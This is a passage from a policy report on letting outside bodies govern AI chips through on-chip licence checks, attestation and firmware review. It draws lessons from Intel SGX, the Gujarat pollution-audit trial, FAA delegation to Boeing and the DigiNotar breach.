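3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit, then adds to its allowance.
4. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it gets another licence.

Each block also does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or directing data, so the chip gives wrong results if a few blocks stop. To use an unlicensed chip, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

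Most of a block's 40,000 transistors check signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

Outside experts could examine a circuit this small very thoroughly. They would also have to examine its connections to the rest of the chip, which the vendor designs. A perfect block would be useless if data could bypass it, so Petrie wants auditors to confirm that every data route passes through several blocks. He says adding the blocks would take substantial work by the leading chip designers and could complicate the physical layout. A faulty block could also stop a chip with a valid licence.

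The random numbers are another weak point, because a block that repeats one might accept an old licence again. Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are hard to verify. He suggests adding some blocks that count their licences instead, and others that rely on different cryptography or none, so that one mistake would not defeat them all. However, some of these alternatives need a secret shared between the block and the governor. Somebody would have to install it before the chip was sold, and the governor would have to trust them not to keep a copy.

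In the main design, the random number in a licence request doesn't identify the chip that generated it, so a governor enforcing export controls could not tell whether the request came from an approved data centre in Malaysia or a hidden one in Shenzhen. The governor could cap the number of licences per owner, but that would limit only how many chips the owner ran, not where they were. To tie a licence to one chip, the governor would need the chip to sign the request with its device key, which the vendor installs.

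The design would also require far more signatures from the governor. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, one round of renewals would take a billion signatures, or about 390 a second spread over thirty days. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes per request, though at 16 bytes for each random number, 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny, but the owner of a data centre with no internet connection may object to sending out any data.

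Petrie says that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture and that new chips take even longer to displace old ones, but gives no more specific timetable. According to Ansari, CNAS expects that deploying on-chip mechanisms widely enough will take another four years after development. Adding CNAS's development estimate brings the total to between five and a half and eight years, if security blocks are typical.

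### An enclosure around the chip

The licence check could instead run on a separate processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, as in the flexHEG proposals. A different company could make that processor, and Ansari notes that the designers recommend starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source security chip designs. Auditors could then read the processor's whole design without seeing the vendor's chip layout.

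This design probably reduces the governor's dependence on the vendor more than any other, but Ansari points out that a single processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

The enclosure also depends partly on the vendor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a sensor that wipes the device's secrets if somebody breaks in. The device could also make the AI chip useless by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it, but the vendor would have to build those fuses into the chip. Without them, a smuggler who got the chip out intact might be able to install it in an ordinary server.

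### Witnesses on the production line

A device key is good evidence of a chip's identity only if no copy exists outside the chip. The vendor could keep copies, or register keys for chips that do not exist. Software using either kind of key could pass as a chip in an approved data centre, and if the key was a copy, the real chip could be running somewhere else.

According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, each processor with SGX, a security feature that protects programs, has its own root key. Intel knows all these keys because it uses them to support attestation. Customers trust Intel to store the keys securely and use them only as it has documented.

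Each chip could instead generate its own key and release only the public half. Outside witnesses at the factory could check the software on the machines that collect the public keys and confirm that the number of registered keys matched the number of chips. Keeping one witness on a production line around the clock would take about five people. At the $240,000 a year that the Congressional Budget Office assumes for a BIS employee, that comes to $1.2 million a year per line.

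This would be affordable, but the witnesses could not see inside the chip, so they would rely on the inspectors who had taken apart the sample to confirm that the key stayed there. Witnesses also cannot help with chips already sold. According to Ansari, the factory fuses the H100's keys into the chip during manufacture, and no later inspection could prove that nobody had copied them.

### A second signature on the firmware

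The vendor can change firmware long after the sale. The chip could require two signatures on every release, one from the vendor and one from an outside reviewer, so that the vendor couldn't remove a licence check alone. The reviewer would read the source code, compile it, and confirm that the result was identical to the file the vendor wanted to release.

The chip would have to enforce the requirement for a second signature in the first code it runs at startup, which normally can't be changed after manufacture. If the rule were only in the firmware, the vendor could remove it in the next release. Existing chips therefore probably can't be given a second-signature requirement that binds the vendor.

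Reviewers with the right skills are scarce, and the vendor may not want to show them its code. Review also delays security patches, so a ten-day review would give attackers ten more days to exploit each flaw. The reviewer could sign urgent patches immediately and read them afterwards, but then the vendor might call everything urgent. As a compromise, urgent releases could stop working after thirty days unless the reviewer had approved them by then, but the chip would need a reliable way to measure that time.

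A public log of firmware releases would be a cheaper safeguard. The vendor would publish a fingerprint of every release in a list that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the key-holder would license only chips whose attestation matched an entry. This could work with existing chips and would make it harder for the vendor to give one customer a special version. But a chip whose firmware ignored licences could run without one, so the log might provide evidence only if investigators later seized the chip.

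Publishing the code itself would let anyone look for flaws, including attackers. The vendor could publish only the part that checks licences, but unpublished code on the same processor might switch the check off. Open source is more useful if the check runs on a separate processor, where auditors can see all the code that runs.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company uses several of these methods to protect its customers' data when it runs some of its AI features on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware and says it will publish all the software for inspection. Its phones and computers trust only software that Apple has approved. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors. It also gave outside auditors and some researchers early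 access to the original version of the service, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

A governor could ask for evidence from a server's processor as well as its Nvidia GPU, so that a forger would need to deceive or corrupt two companies. That would help establish which machine was responding and what software it was running. It would not show that the licence check inside the GPU worked, because the processor's maker cannot inspect Nvidia's circuits any better than the governor can.

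### How Intel gave up launch control

Intel has already handed over a power much like issuing operating licences. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, run a program in a protected area called an enclave, which even the operating system cannot read. At first, the processor would run an enclave only if Intel had approved it, a restriction known as launch control.

Intel's engineers first tried to add SGX to Linux, the open-source operating system, in April 2016. Sakkinen (2019), who worked for Intel, sums up that version in *SGX Upstreaming Story* as "Only Intel blessed enclaves", followed by a sad face.

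The Linux developer Andy Lutomirski explained the objection the following year. As far as he knew, developers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to learn how Intel's approval process worked, and he was unwilling to sign. Some people had defended launch control as part of the foundation of SGX's security. Lutomirski (2017), in *Re: SGX notes from KS/LPC*, replied that "it's just licensing", because the protection would work equally well without it. He conceded that launch control might make SGX less useful to malware writers.

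In *SGX notes from KS/LPC* (2017), Lutomirski wrote that Linux should require that developers be able to write enclaves, and to recompile and share each other's, without paying a fee or signing a contract. He accepted restrictions as long as the computer's owner chose them. In another message, he said that Linux should not include a driver that allowed only Intel-approved code, but could support cryptographic rules under the owner's control.

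The solution was a small processor change that Intel named flexible launch control. Newer models have four registers, or small storage slots, that together store the fingerprint of a public key. Whoever holds the matching private key can approve enclaves. If the registers are writable, the operating system can replace the fingerprint of Intel's key with that of a key the owner chose.

The computer's start-up firmware can still lock the registers, a practice Lutomirski wanted Linux to discourage very strongly. When Linux added SGX support, it did not allow enclaves on machines where the registers were missing or locked, as Christopherson explained in *x86/{cpufeatures,msr}: Add Intel SGX Launch Control hardware bits* (2020). By then the code had gone through more than forty revisions, according to Phoronix's *Intel SGX2 Support Coming With Linux 6.0*.

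It is unclear how much the Linux developers' resistance influenced Intel. Sakkinen dates the first plans for flexible launch control to a Linux conference in 2016, but a 2019 Intel talk at SysTEX, a workshop on secure computing, presented the change as a response to feedback on SGX. Intel also had less to lose than a chip governor would, because it gave up only a say over which programs could use one feature, and the processor worked without that feature.

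To support the older processors, Lutomirski also suggested that Intel sign one small program that would let Linux make the decisions from then on. A vendor could do something similar for existing AI chips by signing firmware that names an outside governor, though the vendor could undo this with another release.

Flexible launch control moved the decision to the owner, but an operating licence has to work against an owner who may want to break the rules, so a register that the owner can rewrite would be useless. Petrie's key is permanently wired, so nobody can replace it. A chip could instead accept a new governor's key only if both the current governor and the vendor signed the change. A bankrupt governor could then pass on its role, but a corrupt one could keep its role by refusing to sign.

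### Who checks Intel's chips now

Intel has also let other organisations take over part of attestation. At first, a company that wanted to confirm an enclave was genuine sent the evidence to Intel, which checked it. This did not suit customers whose networks had no internet connection, or those who did not want to leave decisions about trust to an outside company.

Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) offered them the parts to build their own attestation services. The new service's enclave needed access to a number that identifies the processor, so these services relied on flexible launch control, which now let the owner decide which enclaves got that access.

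Under the newer system, the organisation downloads and stores a certificate from Intel for each processor. An enclave on the processor then signs a statement about the software it is running. The organisation checks that the signature leads back through the certificates to Intel's root key, that Intel has not revoked any of them, and that the processor has the latest security updates. Intel does not take part in the check and need not know that it happened.

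Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* says that the company has discontinued its original service, so this is now the only kind of remote attestation for SGX. Intel sells a newer verification service, but customers don't have to use it.

Outside key-holders still need Intel's certificates, revocation lists and data on which updates are secure. According to Sharemind, only Intel knows the private root key. The enclave that signs attestation statements is generally Intel's too, according to Intel's documentation. The Fedora Project, which produces a version of Linux, counts eight basic enclaves that Intel builds, signs and distributes, and says they do the same job as firmware. Its *Intel SGX Software Stack* says users can rebuild these enclaves from source code and sign them with their own key, though with some "subtle limitations".

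Independent verifiers can decide whether to trust a particular machine, but they rely on Intel to tell them which machines are genuine and which are out of date. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in Intel's SGX, and after each one, even a verifier that runs its own service has to wait for Intel to update this data.

Nvidia could make the same arrangement for its existing chips. If it published the certificates, the revocation lists and the expected measurements for every firmware release, BIS or an independent body could check attestations without asking Nvidia whether they pass. Nvidia would then find it harder to approve one customer's chips on easier terms than another's.

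### Which jobs can move

| Job | On existing chips | On new chips | What the vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing operating licences | An outsider can do it through firmware, but the vendor can reverse this | The hardware can fix the outsider's public key permanently | Connecting the licence check to the rest of the chip |
| Checking attestations | An outsider can do it if the vendor publishes the necessary data | The same | Reporting flaws and out-of-date firmware |
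| Approving firmware | Outsiders can review and log releases but not block them | The chip can require a second signature | Writing the firmware |
| Installing device keys | Too late | Witnesses can watch, and a separate registrar can certify the public keys | Building the key storage into the chip |
| Designing the licence check | Only in firmware, which the vendor has to sign | Another firm can design a security block or an enclosure | Integrating the design and supplying the chip's technical details |

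An outsider could therefore take over verification fairly soon. It could also issue licences on existing chips, but only while the vendor cooperated. A government that wanted this arrangement to last would need a law or contract barring the vendor from releasing firmware that removes the check. The stronger technical protections would require new chips.

Even then, the vendor would design the rest of the chip and know more about its faults than anyone else. Outside auditors can check that work, but they would have to review the layout and take apart a sample of each new design. Nvidia has brought out three generations of data-centre chips since 2022, so auditors would need to repeat this about every two years.

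## How auditors, certifiers and delegated inspectors have behaved elsewhere

If a vendor chose and paid the auditors who examined each new generation of its chips, the auditors might be no stricter than the vendor itself. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of the firms that measure factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditors whom the factory hires

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Until 2015 each plant chose and paid its auditor, as companies that need an audit usually do.

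As safeguards, the court had required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

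The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random for the new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
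- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the firms they were checking.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

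To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants still under it, without warning the auditors. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for boiler dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor inventing a reading would have good reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

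The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but 39% of the dust readings were still just under the limit, when only 14% should have been.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked both for plants that had hired them and for plants to which the researchers had assigned them. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when it had been assigned to the plant than when the plant had hired it. The trial therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. For chips, this suggests that who hires the auditors matters more than which auditors a governor accredits.

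### What honest reports changed

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the comparison plants. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The exact size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

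The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest threats for the worst violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports made little difference to plants that had no serious penalty to fear. Accurate location reports would likewise do little to deter smugglers if BIS rarely acted on them.

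Around 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, although the regulator could shut them down for it. Duflo and colleagues suspect the worst polluters were the most likely to skip the audit. Better auditors can't help when a plant or data centre refuses to admit them.

The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor who expected re-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire.

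The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, and began the new system in January 2015 after the court agreed. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new rules included double-checking the auditors' work. But 3ie, which funded the trial, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that nobody was yet repeating measurements on site four years later. Officials reviewed the auditors' reports instead. 3ie got no explanation, but suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could be responsible.

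The permanent system may still be better than the old one, but it is hard to tell without re-checks, because the researchers detected the false reports by comparing them with a second set of measurements.

A body governing AI chips could adopt all of these measures. BIS, for example, could assign inspectors to overseas data centres at random, pay them from a levy on vendors, and send a second team to re-check one site in five. If each visit cost $20,000, 1,000 inspections and 200 re-checks a year would cost $24 million, which a levy of $24 on each of a million chips would cover.

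### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing appoint employees to approve parts of their designs on the agency's behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Congress required the FAA to have such a programme, according to Good Morning America. The appointed employees legally work for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions. A chip vendor would have a similar role if BIS let the vendor's engineers certify that the vendor's own licence check worked.

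The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

Democratic majority staff on a House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineers and managers, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing had test data showing that one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this result, and in several cases the Boeing employees who represented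 the FAA inside the company failed to pass on important safety information. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists these employees' conflict of interest among five main causes, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment.

FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, so its staff were not much of a safeguard. A government department can therefore end up favouring the company it supervises even though it sells nothing. The case against Boeing's delegated inspectors is strong, but officials might still have missed the problem if they had done all the work themselves.

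The aircraft also met the official requirements. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said it was "compliant and not safe". Even an honest inspector who checks only whether rules are met will miss any danger they don't cover. Location checks on AI chips have a similar gap, because they don't show who is renting the chips.

FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes an outside expert committee that opposed dismantling the FAA's delegated certification process, which it credited with helping to make American aviation the safest in the world. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, and the FAA would need many more engineers to take over their certification work. Nvidia could similarly argue that it knows its chips best and that BIS would need many more engineers to do the work itself.

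Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the employees who do the delegated work. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers appoint, assign them FAA advisers, and punish companies that interfere with their work. Two months later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) called the law a response to "significant cultural and structural deficiencies". But Boeing still pays the employees it appoints.

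In February 2024, a group of experts set up under the law reported that Boeing had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against delegated inspectors, but that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and furloughs. The month before, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. That was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence of how well Boeing now certifies designs.

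The FAA has also shown that a government can take back a power it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it didn't begin to return some of that work until September 2025. It could do this because it still had inspectors able to take over. If BIS delegated all its location checks to Nvidia and kept no engineers of its own, it would find it much harder to threaten to take the checks back.

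### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate stating its public key, and the browser accepts the certificate if an authority on its list has signed it. DigiNotar was therefore an outside key-holder whose signature other companies' products accepted, much as an independent chip governor would be.

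An intruder broke into the outer network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. This timeline comes from *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm that investigated. The investigators found 531 false certificates and thought there might be more. An attacker used one for google.com to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, and may have read people's email.

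DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, so the intruder probably could not copy them. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, and apparently left some keys active so that the servers could sign routine lists of revoked certificates. While a key was active, anyone who controlled the server could also use it to sign false certificates, without copying it. One smartcard was reportedly in a vault throughout, which would have kept its key safe.

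A chip governor that signed thousands of licences a day would have the same weakness, because its daily key would have to stay active. An intruder could use that key until the governor replaced it, even if the main key were kept offline. To limit the damage, the signing module could require a second person's approval to sign more than a fixed number of licences a day.

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired a broken routine test. It revoked the ones it found and hired a security firm, but did not promptly tell its customers or the government. *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, a decision by the Dutch telecoms regulator OPTA, mentions a security report dated 27 July, which the bankrupt company's receiver supplied that December.

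The public found out about the attack because a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a Google support forum on 28 August. Chrome displayed the warning because it had its own list of which authorities could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Google, whose check exposed the attack, had its own reasons to care and did not rely on DigiNotar's assurances.

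### Audits that missed the basics

DigiNotar had an independent audit every year. Yet *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists weak administrator passwords, insufficient logging and no antivirus protection. Incompetence was the immediate cause of the failure, and DigiNotar's secrecy then gave the attacker several more weeks.

Supervision had failed as well. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's letter to parliament, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2012), reported that the government had relied heavily on audit reports before the break-in. A review found that the audits should have paid more attention to the computers as well as to management procedures. No regulator had any power over ordinary web certificates.

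The government responded by requiring yearly break-in tests of the systems that issue its own certificates, along with monthly security scans and better logs. Auditors would have to report what they had tested and everything they had found, instead of listing only the problems. Regulators would inspect companies' systems on site. The minister declined to take over the audits completely, because that might drive scarce expertise out of private firms. BIS might face a similar problem if it stopped using outside auditors, since few people can check the security of an AI chip.

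These changes addressed most of DigiNotar's failings but came too late to save the company. The intruder had altered its logs, which were on the same servers as the software that issued certificates, so nobody could list all the false certificates. Browser makers had to stop trusting the company altogether, and it went bankrupt in September.

Dutch public services needed time to replace their certificates. The last of the government's own DigiNotar certificates was revoked on 28 September, nearly a month after the government publicly withdrew its trust. The tax authority kept using some others after November. The minister advised organisations to keep a spare certificate from another supplier. Owners of AI chips could similarly keep a spare licence from a second governor, though this would give thieves a second key to steal.

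### Putting every certificate on a public list

National reforms could not solve the wider problem that browsers trusted too many certificate authorities, about 600 according to ENISA, and any of them could vouch for any website. Google's engineers proposed a partial solution called Certificate Transparency and published a specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit each certificate to logs that anyone can read and that can't be edited secretly. The log returns a signed receipt, and browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without one. Chrome has required this for all newly issued public certificates since 2018.

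The logs let a website's owner see a false certificate, though they do not prevent an authority from issuing one. With their help, Google discovered in September 2015 that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it had been testing its systems. Investigators later found many more improper certificates, and by late 2018 the main browsers no longer trusted Symantec's old certificates.

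This also partly answered ENISA's 2011 concern that some certificate authorities were too large to remove. Browser makers removed Symantec gradually and gave websites more than a year to find replacements. They could wait because they had found bad practice rather than an intruder actively using the keys.

A chip governor could log a fingerprint of every operating licence, and chips could reject licences that were not in the log. Anyone who stole the governance key would then have to log each licence they issued. But Google monitors the logs of web certificates because a false certificate for google.com harms Google, whereas a smuggler who receives an improper licence has no reason to report it. BIS would therefore need to monitor the licence log, and could start by comparing the number of licences in it with the number of applications the governor had approved.

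### Where AI chips are different

The auditors in Gujarat only reported pollution, and the regulator decided what to do about it. A chip governor could stop a data centre, so it would need to avoid wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. If it rewarded inspectors for each violation they found, they might report violations that did not exist. The Gujarat scheme avoided this by rewarding auditors whose readings matched a second measurement. A second team could also confirm where a chip was, but no instrument can show who is behind a shell company, so accurate inspections would be much easier to reward than accurate licensing decisions.

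The bribes could also be much larger. An audit in the trial paid about $900, whereas the shell company's 2,400 chips were worth at least $24 million. Suppose an inspector would lose $1 million in future income if a re-check exposed a false report, and the chance of a re-check was 20%. The expected loss would be $200,000, and a smuggler could exceed that by offering 1% of the chips' value. Re-checking every large shipment would raise the expected loss to $1 million, and the threat of prison would add to it.

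A hostile government might not need bribes, because it could threaten an inspector's relatives or break into the governor's network. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found several traces pointing to an intruder in Iran, though this does not prove that the Iranian government was responsible. Random assignment would protect less against a state that could approach every inspector in advance, so a governor would have to keep assignments secret until shortly before each visit.

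Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but perhaps only a handful of companies could inspect AI chips competently. If there were three, assigned at random, a smuggler who had corrupted one would get it a third of the time. Drawing again each year would help, since the chance of getting the corrupted firm three years running would be only one in 27. But each new firm would have to learn the data centre's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that is expensive.

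With so few firms, each would have a valuable reputation to protect, which might make it more careful. Duflo and colleagues doubt this is enough, given the record of concentrated audit markets in the United States. The firms might also want consulting work from Nvidia, which would tempt them to go easy on it even if a central fund paid for the inspections. A governor could ban them from taking such work, but some might then decide that inspecting chips was not worth it.

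Browser makers could drop DigiNotar because websites had hundreds of other authorities to choose from. If one governor licensed every AI chip and an intruder used its key, no other body could issue licences. The government would have to accept licences that might be false or let honest customers' chips stop until the governor had a new key.
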